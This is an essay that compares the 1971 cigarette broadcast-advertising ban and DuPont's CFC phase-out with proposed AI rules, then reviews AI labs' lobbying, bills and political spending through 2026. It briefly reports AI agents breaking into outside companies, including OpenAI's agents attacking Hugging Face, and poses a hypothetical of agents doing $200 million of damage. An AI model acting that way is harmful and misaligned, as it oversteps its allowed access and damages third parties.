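American cigarette makers stopped advertising on television and radio in 1971, and during the 1990s chemical companies stopped making most of the gases that damage the ozone layer. Companies in both industries had reasons not to stop alone, but binding rules made their competitors stop too. The companies also found ways to profit from these rules, and the cigarette rule may have done little to reduce smoking.

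### The cigarette makers' offer

In the late 1960s six companies sold more than 99% of American cigarettes. Doron (1979) explains in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* that they rarely competed on price. A company earned about one and a half cents on each pack, so a one-cent price cut would have cost it two-thirds of its profit. They competed through advertising instead, mostly to persuade smokers to switch brands. Each company's commercials took customers from its rivals, whose commercials then won some of them back.

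Broadcast advertising became much more damaging to the cigarette industry in 1967, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, decided that stations carrying cigarette commercials must also give free time to anti-smoking messages. From 1968 to 1970, stations gave these messages about $50 million worth of airtime a year. Judge J. Skelly Wright described the companies' problem in his dissent in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. No company could stop advertising without losing ground to the others, but their commercials kept the anti-smoking messages on the air, and those messages drove customers away from all of them.

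On 22 July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that all nine American manufacturers were ready to stop advertising on television and radio. According to Time's *Tobacco*, they would stop at the end of the year if broadcasters agreed, and otherwise by September 1970, when their main contracts ended. They asked for an exemption from antitrust law because they feared broadcasters would accuse them of collusion and sue for triple damages. Broadcasters earned about $225 million a year from cigarette commercials and opposed any exemption.

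Regulators were also putting pressure on the companies. The FCC had threatened to ban the commercials, and the FTC wanted health warnings in cigarette advertisements. Both agencies said they would drop their plans if the companies' withdrawal worked. *Inhaling Democracy*, a history of cigarette advertising in West Germany, reports that manufacturers there were likewise willing in 1969 to give up television advertising if the pressure for a law became too great.

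Congress chose a mandate instead of an antitrust exemption. The Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act, which became law in April 1970, banned cigarette advertising on radio and television after 1 January 1971, so the companies no longer needed an agreement with one another. The Act let the commercials run about three months longer than the companies had offered. It also stopped states from imposing stricter rules on cigarette advertising and delayed action by the FTC. Six companies that owned radio stations challenged the ban in court and lost by two votes to one.

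### Who gained from the advertising ban

Doron reports that the companies spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, even though they bought more space in newspapers and magazines. He found that their spending stayed below its 1964–71 average for the next five years, but Qi (2013), in *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, found that spending passed its pre-ban level within five years. Doron and Qi may have counted different kinds of spending, since the companies increasingly used discounts and payments to shops. Using a model of competition between the companies, Qi attributes 74% of the rebound to how the industry developed after the ban and 26% to learning.

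If Qi is right, the companies eventually found other ways to spend the money the ban had saved them. A cap on computing power for AI training could have a similar weakness, because labs could spend their savings on developing more efficient training methods.

There is better evidence that the 1971 ban on television and radio cigarette advertising weakened competition. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, compared several indicators of competition before and after the ban and concluded that competition had fallen. Holak and Reddy (1986), in *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban*, found that smokers became significantly more likely to keep buying the same brand. Gallet (1999), in *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior In The Cigarette Industry*, found that advertising had stimulated competition before the ban but had no significant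 effect on total demand.

Economists disagree more about profits. Eckard found that industry profits rose significantly. Mitchell and Mulherin reached a similar conclusion in 1988 from an event study, which measures how share prices move when investors learn of a new rule. But Johnson and colleagues in 1991 and Lamdin in 1999 also ran event studies and found no such benefit. Event studies are hard to do well for a law that investors had expected for months.

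In *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency*, Iwasaki and Tremblay (2009) used annual data from 1963 to 2002, rather than share prices, to estimate the cheapest way for the cigarette industry to achieve its sales. Before the ban, radio and television carried about 70% of cigarette advertising, but the industry as a whole would have done best with no advertising there. In their main statistical model, the ban reduced the inefficiency caused by a poor mix of marketing methods by about 71%. This fits a prisoner's dilemma, but Iwasaki and Tremblay call it an indirect test, and they had only eight years of data from before the ban.

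Doron also thinks the ban protected the six big companies from new competitors, who could no longer advertise on national television. That is plausible, but the six already had almost the entire market, so the ban can't have added much to their combined share. The mix of products also kept changing, with low-tar brands growing from less than 1% of the market in the late 1960s to about 16% in 1976.

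The biggest company did not necessarily gain the most. In 1968 the brokerage Smith, Barney estimated that a ban would have raised that year's earnings per share by about 25% at R. J. Reynolds, the market leader, and by more than 60% at two smaller companies, Liggett & Myers and Lorillard. Weaker companies can therefore have a strong reason to want a truce that also suits the leader. *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry* found a more familiar pattern after Quebec banned advertising to children, with older and better-known brands gaining at the expense of newer ones.

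The public gained much less than supporters of the cigarette ban had hoped. When the commercials ended, stations no longer had to broadcast the anti-smoking messages. Wright blamed this for a recovery in smoking, citing these figures from the Department of Agriculture:

| Year | Cigarettes consumed in the US | On television and radio |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 549.2 billion | Commercials, with few anti-smoking messages |
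| 1968 | 545.7 billion | Both |
| 1969 | 528.9 billion | Both |
| 1970 | 536.4 billion | Both |
| 1971 | 546.0 billion (projected) | No commercials and few anti-smoking messages |

The figures are weaker evidence than Wright thought, because he dated the end of the cigarette commercials to 1 January 1970, a year too early. Consumption rose by 1.4% in 1970, while stations were still broadcasting both the commercials and the anti-smoking messages. Doron's later figures show that total sales grew by an average of 2.5% a year in the five years after the ban, though part of that increase came from population growth. Losing the anti-smoking messages probably did some harm, but these figures cannot show how much.

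In *Compromise or Capitulation*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) consider the ban a strategic error by the health campaigners who supported it. The law restrained an expensive form of competition, but the companies kept selling the product that killed people. An AI law could fail in the same way if it reduced what the labs spend competing with one another but left dangerous models in use.

### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

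Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. DuPont, which sold them under the name Freon, made about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the theory, but promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that its CFCs endangered health.

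The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Few other countries did the same, and other uses of CFCs kept growing. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to limit American production of CFCs for all uses, DuPont and other companies formed a lobbying group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. They argued that limits on American companies alone would shift sales to foreign producers and do little for the ozone layer. The EPA did not adopt the proposal under President Reagan, and DuPont soon wound down its search for substitutes. DuPont's argument for an international rule was sound, but its main effect in the early 1980s was to prevent regulation in the United States.

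DuPont changed its position in September 1986, when it and the Alliance came out in favour of an international limit on CFCs. They meant a limit on growth, which was much less than a phase-out. A year later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which went further. It required industrial countries to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

The treaty also dealt with countries that might stay outside. It could take effect only after countries accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it, so nobody had to start cutting alone. Members then had to stop importing CFCs from countries that refused to join. Developing countries got ten more years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade limits made joining the better choice once enough others had joined.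 In terms of the two-lab payoff tables, the limits helped turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

Even then DuPont did not plan to stop making CFCs. Three senators wrote to its chairman, Richard Heckert, in early 1988 to remind him of the company's promise. He replied on 4 March that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the heavily populated parts of the northern hemisphere. DuPont announced on 24 March that it would phase out CFCs completely, which the treaty did not yet require.

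#### Science, substitutes or fear of acting alone?

New evidence explains the 1988 decision well, because Heckert changed his mind within three weeks and the panel's report came out between his two statements. It explains the earlier change, in September 1986, less well. British scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, but nobody had yet established its cause. Newer forecasts did suggest that continued growth in CFCs would deplete the ozone layer, which was a reason to accept a limit on growth.

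Fear of a purely American rule fits the 1986 timing better. Environmentalists had sued the EPA, and the resulting court timetable required the agency to decide by late 1987 whether to regulate CFCs. DuPont had argued for years that American companies should not have to cut back alone, and now it looked likely that they would. An international limit would at least apply to its European and Japanese competitors too.

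DuPont could sell substitutes after a phase-out of CFCs. Its chemists already knew of several candidates, but these would cost customers considerably more than CFCs, so there would be little market for them without a binding limit. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont supported regulation as a strategy for profit. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that some European producers had similar suspicions at the time and believed American companies had secretly developed substitutes.

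The strong version of that suspicion is hard to believe, because DuPont had let its research lapse for about five years and its British competitor ICI opened a commercial plant for the main new refrigerant at about the same time. The weaker version is convincing, because DuPont had the money and skill to compete in the market for substitutes, so a phase-out threatened it less than it threatened a company that could make only CFCs.

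DuPont most likely supported a treaty because it feared acting alone, and accepted a complete phase-out because of the science. It could probably afford both because it had the prospect of selling substitutes, and because CFCs brought in only about $600 million a year, around 2% of its revenue. Still, DuPont might not have stopped without a treaty. It had promised in the 1970s to act on good evidence, but it acted only after its competitors faced limits too.

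### How a rule can pay the companies it restrains

In *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (1982), the economists Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick explained how a costly rule can make an industry richer. A rule that limits output can raise prices as a cartel would. Suppose a company makes 100 million kilograms of a chemical for 80 cents each and sells them for $1 each, earning $20 million. A rule then halves every producer's output, and scarcity raises the price to $1.60. The company now sells 50 million kilograms and earns 80 cents on each, so its profit doubles to $40 million, at its customers' expense.

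When the EPA limited CFC production, it gave existing American producers free allowances based on their 1986 output and gave newcomers none. The agency expected rising prices to bring those producers large windfall profits. Congress responded by taxing ozone-depleting chemicals from 1990, which took part of the gain for the public. DuPont still continued its phase-out, and later moved the deadline to an earlier date.

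A rule can also help a large company by costing its smaller rivals more per unit. Suppose compliance costs every company $50 million a year. That is 5 cents a unit for a company that sells a billion units, but 50 cents for one that sells 100 million. If the price rises by 10 cents and sales stay the same, the large company gains $50 million a year after paying for compliance, while the small one loses $40 million. Exemptions for existing products can have the same effect.

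Maloney and McCormick looked for such gains in share prices. They found that investors in textile companies gained from a federal limit on cotton dust in factories, and that investors in metal smelters gained from a court decision that made it harder to build new smelters in areas with clean air. Later researchers disputed the textile result, so the theory shows that companies can profit from a rule, but not how often they do.

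Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the FTC, described the politics in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists support a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law and the bootleggers quietly help pay for the campaign, without the two groups ever needing to meet.

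Health advocates and cigarette companies both supported the 1970 cigarette law, and in 2009 health groups and Philip Morris both backed a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. Glantz and colleagues argue that even a perfect law would have benefited Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market and Philip Morris led it. The 2009 law also let products already on the market by February 2007 skip the approval that new ones would need. An AI licensing law that exempted existing models would give the same advantage to the labs that had released them.

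In 1997, the cigarette companies again asked for antitrust immunity, as part of a proposed national settlement of lawsuits against them. FTC staff found that industry profits could rise substantially, partly because of the exemption, and estimated that the manufacturers would keep about two-thirds of any extra revenue from closer coordination. The possibility that companies would use a waiver to raise their profits is another reason to prefer a mandate.

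#### What a company's motive can show

A company can be both the Baptist and the bootlegger, supporting a rule out of conviction and self-interest. DuPont's managers could have believed the scientists and also looked forward to selling more expensive refrigerants. An AI lab's founder could sincerely fear a catastrophe and also notice that limiting the pace of development would preserve the lab's lead. Proof of the selfish motive would not disprove the sincere one, and neither motive would settle whether the rule was a good idea.

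Industry opposition is no better a test of whether a rule will work. Glantz and colleagues regard the law requiring smoke-free flights as the one clear public health success against tobacco in Congress, and the industry fought it fiercely. But the Montreal Protocol succeeded with the support of the largest CFC producer. Both rules worked because they restrained the harmful activity itself, whereas the broadcast ban restrained only some of the advertising for it. A company's motive matters more when outsiders have to rely on its word, for instance about what a rule would cost or whether a safer product exists.

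### Where the comparison with AI fails

Scientists could measure the harm from cigarettes and CFCs. By 1964 the US surgeon general had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and ground stations and satellites could track the ozone layer. AI agents have already done measurable damage by attacking outside companies, but the disasters that worry the labs most are still forecasts. This difference is smaller than it looks, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They began with partial cuts and tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992 as the evidence improved. A law on AI could also start with modest limits and scheduled reviews.

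Breaches were also much easier to detect. Anyone with a television could check whether a cigarette company was obeying the broadcast ban. CFCs came from a limited number of factories, and they leave traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Inspectors can look for large training runs in data centres, but no instrument can detect from a distance that a lab has found a better training method.

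The most important difference between these industries and AI is what a company loses by stopping. A cigarette maker that stopped advertising on television still had its brands, and could have returned a year later with the same product. CFCs were a fifty-year-old technology, so a competitor that kept making them learned little that would put it ahead. A lab that keeps training while others pause gets a better model, which it can use to build the next one. The penalty for breaking an AI rule would therefore have to be much larger, and a country outside the rule would be much harder to ignore.

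DuPont could also afford to give up 2% of its revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on AI models for nearly all of theirs, though they could keep selling existing models during a pause in training. Alphabet and Meta are closer to DuPont's position, since both could rely on advertising revenue for years without a new frontier model.

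## What the companies have lobbied for and against

Critics say the AI companies tell the public that no lab can slow down without a law, then ask legislators to reject the bills they are considering. DuPont did something similar when it argued for years that only an international rule would protect the ozone layer, while lobbying against the rule that American regulators had proposed.

Whether this is hypocrisy depends on the bill. To protect a lab that wants to pause, a bill must bind its rivals too and give somebody the power to make them all stop. A company that asks for this protection and then fights a bill that would have provided it has a contradiction to explain. Opposing a bill that would have left every lab free to race may be selfish, but it is consistent with the request.

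Letters and official submissions are the best evidence of what a company wanted, because federal lobbying reports list the bills a company discussed and the money it spent, but not which side it took. The reports for 2025 show that Meta spent about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

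### Two bills that could have blocked a release

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, came closer to protecting companies that want to pause than any American AI law now in force. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have needed to be able to shut it down completely. They could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have applied to all the frontier labs because they all did business in California.

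Even so, the protection would have been partial. A lab could have kept training a model that was too dangerous to release, and the law would not have helped a cautious lab hold back a model that met the legal standard.

OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle such risks. Google and Meta also opposed it. Meta was especially worried that developers of open models would be held responsible for how other people used their models. Musk supported the bill, although it would have applied to his company xAI.

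Anthropic took a position in between, offering in July 2024 to support SB 1047 only if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to punish companies after a disaster rather than enforce safety standards beforehand, and it wanted to remove a proposed new regulator. Wiener accepted several of the changes, though the attorney general could still go to court over an imminent threat to public safety. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

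Anthropic was more favourable to the final bill than OpenAI, Google or Meta, but it had also helped to remove powers that could have forced a lab to stop before anyone was hurt. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains his "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 by pointing to Anthropic's own safety policy. He writes that a company following a fixed list of requirements can easily put 95% of its compliance effort into things that turn out to matter very little, while the biggest risks are not on the list. When this happens, a law is harder to rewrite than a company's own policy.

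OpenAI's opposition is harder to reconcile with its earlier statements. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. That same month he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that the labs might agree to limit how fast capabilities grew each year, backed by a new organisation. Fifteen months later OpenAI opposed a bill that would have blocked only dangerous releases. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

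The other bill was the original version of New York's RAISE Act, which would have banned releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Meta, called it unworkable. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2025 that it was too broad and might endanger smaller companies, though Anthropic took no official position at that stage. OpenAI and Anthropic say they supported RAISE, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed no longer contained the ban.

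### Laws that required disclosure

Most of the rules the companies have supported would not require any company to pause. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature passed it, but said it would still prefer a federal law to a "patchwork of state regulations", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. The month before, OpenAI had written to Governor Newsom asking California to treat a lab as compliant if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have replaced a legal duty to the state with voluntary commitments.

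OpenAI has since become much more supportive. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to add rules to SB 53 that would require developers to notify any organisation whose systems their models had broken into during development or testing (Fortune, 2026). Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, lists SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws that OpenAI has supported. He also endorses four more California bills, including SB 813, which would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which would regulate AI auditors. Both had passed the legislature and were on their way to the governor. Lehane acknowledges that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four, and says it changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities.

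In Illinois the two companies agreed on SB 315 but disagreed on another bill, SB 3444. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage. A developer would have qualified if it had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. If anything, the bill would have made it harder for directors to justify a pause, because it would have reduced the risk of ruinous lawsuits after an accident, which is one of their better business reasons for pausing. Two months later, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) said that liability law should not contain "blanket safe harbors".

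Companies split over the EU's Code of Practice mostly on issues other than pausing. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed it but warned that Europe's rules might slow AI there. xAI said the chapters it rejected would harm innovation.

These disclosure rules offered very little protection to a company that wanted to pause, so a company that opposed one was not rejecting such protection. For the same reason, a company's support for all of them does not show that it would accept a rule that could force it to stop.

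### Who wanted to override state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting a federal safety law in their place. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic had annoyed White House officials by lobbying members of Congress against the moratorium. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google and Meta were urging senators to pass it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

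In submissions to the White House in March 2025, Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI proposed relief from state rules for companies that voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. Preemption can help protect a lab that wants to pause if the federal law is stronger than the state laws it replaces, but neither company proposed giving the federal government the power to stop a model.

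The idea returned in March 2026, when the White House sent Congress a framework that called for preemption (Bloomberg Government, *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists*, 2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that combined new federal duties with a three-year override of state laws on AI development (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The duties would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The legal scholar Charlie Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but worse than nothing as written because its preemption was so sweeping (Bullock, *Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

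The safety part became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require risk plans, incident reports and independent audits, and it would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. A columnist in Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest federal proposal so far. (The much stricter Sanders–Casar bill came two months later.)

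Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent testing, supports the FRONTIER Act but thinks the government's powers would come into play too late. It wants officials to be able to press companies to fix safety gaps earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The bill had not had a committee hearing by mid-September, but Obernolte hoped for one in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

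### What OpenAI asked Congress for

OpenAI's call on 9 September for mandatory national rules sounds like a request for protection for companies that want to pause. Lehane wrote that companies needed shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and that safety should come first if a lab cannot meet a safety standard without slowing down. He urged Congress to act before it adjourned but did not endorse a particular federal bill.

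For details, Lehane referred readers to OpenAI's June blueprint, which proposes much less. Companies would have to submit the most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, for evaluation before release. But CAISI's job would be to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". If it missed its deadline, for instance because of a staff shortage, the company could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary, also stresses that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release. Lehane did mention an evaluation that a model must pass, but OpenAI had imposed that requirement on its own internal use of Astra.

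The blueprint would therefore require every frontier lab to undergo an evaluation, but labs could ignore the results. A board that wanted to wait could cite a bad evaluation to its investors, but its rivals would not have to wait. The blueprint says democratic processes, not any single lab, should decide the pace of AI, yet it gives no public body the power to do so. It would also preempt state laws on the same risks, including any future ones that contained a power to stop a model.

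### Anthropic's essays and its draft bill

In June Amodei called for stronger regulation than OpenAI had. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism.

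On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for a court order, and no other agency could halt a model's development, release or internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In June Anthropic had said that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

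Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the criticism in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to turn into legislation. He also said the bill would leave export controls and other national security powers in place, which would make its ban on other agencies narrower than press reports suggested. He promised to revise the section on state laws and said the threshold figures came directly from California law.

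The figures do appear in California's SB 53, but there they define the catastrophes that a company must plan for. Anthropic's draft used them to decide when a court could stop a model, and added the condition that the danger be imminent. A high threshold is much easier to defend for a planning duty than for a court's power to stop a model, because by the time the evidence meets the threshold, the harm may be hard to prevent.

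Suppose a lab's agents break into ten companies and do $200 million of damage, injuring nobody, and an evaluator expects them to do about as much damage again. Anthropic's October draft would require the lab to report the break-ins but would not let a judge stop the model. OpenAI's blueprint would let CAISI recommend fixes, which the lab could decline. The regulator Amodei described in November could order a halt if it judged the risk unacceptable.

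Bullock gave Anthropic some credit for writing a "pretty reasonable" bill when other labs had not written one. He found it better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, such as auditors' access to information, but much weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write new rules. In posts reproduced in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he also suggested that Anthropic might have had a respectable motive for those weaknesses, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse the shutdown and rulemaking powers more easily than any others in the bill. The Trump administration had given Anthropic reason to worry about this by barring it from Pentagon contracts in February and taking its best models offline in June.

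thezvi was unconvinced. He thought Anthropic feared rules against itself more than it worried about a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone. He also objected to the timing, because the outgoing Republican Congress offered the last good chance to trade away state laws for a weak federal one. Both explanations fit the draft. But a company that distrusts the president could have kept the judge and lowered the threshold.

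On 30 November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas, Lotz reports. Together with the powers he proposed over training and speed, this would provide far more protection than the October draft. Tech Trenches notes that the speed limit so far has no bill text, sponsor or committee, and trusts the document written for congressional staff over the one written for the public. The staff document is a reasonable guide to what Anthropic wanted in October, but a less reliable one for December because Cimino had already promised changes.

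### The record in one table

A company that does not appear in a row may still have lobbied in private or through a trade group.

| Rule | Binds all five labs? | Could it compel a pause? | Documented positions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Yes | It could block a release | For: Musk, and Anthropic with doubts. Against: OpenAI, Google, Meta | Newsom vetoed it |
| Moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | No new duties | No | For: Google and Meta, according to the Financial Times. Against: Anthropic | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
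| SB 53, California (2025) | Yes | Only if a lab's own framework requires it | For: Anthropic. OpenAI asked for other ways to comply, and later supported it | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York, original version (2025) | Yes | It could block a release | Against: the AI Alliance, which includes Meta. Anthropic's Clark had concerns | Hochul negotiated the ban away |
| RAISE Act, final version | Yes | No | For: OpenAI, Anthropic | Takes effect in January 2027 |
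| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Only signatories | Yes, by each lab's own criteria | Signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google. xAI signed one chapter. Meta refused | In use |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Yes | No | For: OpenAI, Anthropic | Became law |
| SB 3444, Illinois (2026) | No new power over labs | No | For: OpenAI. Against: Anthropic | Not known to have passed |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California (2026) | They regulate assessors and auditors | No | For: OpenAI | Passed the legislature by September |
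| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Yes | It could halt deployment | Anthropic circulated a weaker alternative | No floor vote by mid-September |
| OpenAI's federal plan (June and September 2026) | Yes | No | For: OpenAI | A proposal |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Yes | Through a judge, above a high threshold | For: Anthropic | Anthropic promised to revise it |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Only signatories | No | Signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | Voluntary |

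Very few of these measures could have made a lab stop anything, and none would have imposed a pause on all five labs at once. The powers in SB 1047, the original RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act apply to one dangerous model at a time. If OpenAI's model failed the standard and Google's passed, Google could carry on. That weakens the claim that the companies have rejected the protection they needed to pause, though such a standard would still have stopped the most reckless lab from gaining an advantage by being reckless.

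### Political money

Super PACs are political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not give to candidates directly. The largest one in AI is Leading the Future, which supports candidates who want a single national approach to regulation. It raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026). Its donors include Brockman, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and the AI search company Perplexity. Reports of its funding list Brockman, not OpenAI, as a donor.

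Public First, a rival network, supports stricter rules. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's money on elections and that Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the super PAC network. The restriction is weaker than it seems, because the group can use Anthropic's money for policy work and have more of its other money left for campaigns.

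| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, Andreessen, Horowitz and others | Leading the Future | $125 million in the second half of 2025 | Individuals and companies |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Trump's political groups | $25 million in 2025 | Personal |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | About $40 million | Company |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million | Personal |
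| Meta | Its own super PACs for state elections | $65 million, of which it later took back $25 million | Company |

*Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the plans for Meta's super PACs and notes that Alphabet has an ordinary corporate PAC that gives to both parties. The law limits ordinary PACs to giving $5,000 per candidate in each election, so they matter far less than super PACs. Musk spent more than $250 million to elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024, but nobody has shown that he did so because of rules on frontier AI.

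Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts total donations from AI developers, executives and investors at over $180 million. That total is a poor measure of opposition to regulation because it includes money that donors spent trying to defeat each other.

The race for one New York congressional seat is the clearest evidence of what some of the money was for. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, including $21.3 million for and against Bores. Think Big, a group funded mostly by Leading the Future, spent over $8 million to defeat him, and he lost. The result could discourage other legislators from sponsoring AI safety bills.

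However, Leading the Future has supported at least one politician who wants to regulate frontier labs. In May it backed Obernolte, praising his leadership on AI and innovation, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Two months later, he introduced the FRONTIER Act. His approach would replace state rules with federal ones, which the super PAC says it wants.

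AI super PACs had less success in the general election. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans they supported lost, and that Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Some donors had already pulled back. Brockman cancelled a further $25 million gift in September, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing the New York Times. He may have changed his mind about regulation or noticed that voters disliked the industry's spending.

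### How well the charge fits each company

The charge fits OpenAI best. Its leaders proposed licences and a speed limit in 2023, and the company opposed SB 1047 a year later. It has since become much more supportive of disclosure and audits, but its blueprint would still give the federal evaluator no power to block a release. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI had said nothing about a Florida proposal that would let the state suspend an AI company. OpenAI could fairly object to a rule that might stop it alone, but that objection would not apply to a federal blocking power that covered every frontier lab, which its blueprint leaves out.

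Brockman's donations count against him personally more than against OpenAI. But he is the company's president, and in November he signed its statement calling for limits on superintelligence. If OpenAI wants a law that can restrain every lab, it should at least explain how that fits with its president's support for a group that spent millions to defeat the sponsor of such a law.

Anthropic has the best record on the rules that became law, and it fought the moratorium that Google and Meta reportedly wanted. The charge is still partly right. Anthropic helped narrow SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it. In October 2026, a month after its chief executive asked the world to slow down, it was offering Congress a draft with a weaker emergency power than the one in a bill already before the House. Amodei's November proposals would correct this if Anthropic lobbies for them as hard as it lobbied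 for the draft.

Google has opposed SB 1047 and asked for preemption, while Hassabis has publicly agreed that frontier development needs pacing. Google has asked for regulation that would protect companies that pause much less often than OpenAI or Anthropic has. In July, Hassabis proposed a gate for frontier models. Tech Trenches considers it weaker in some respects than Amodei's later version.

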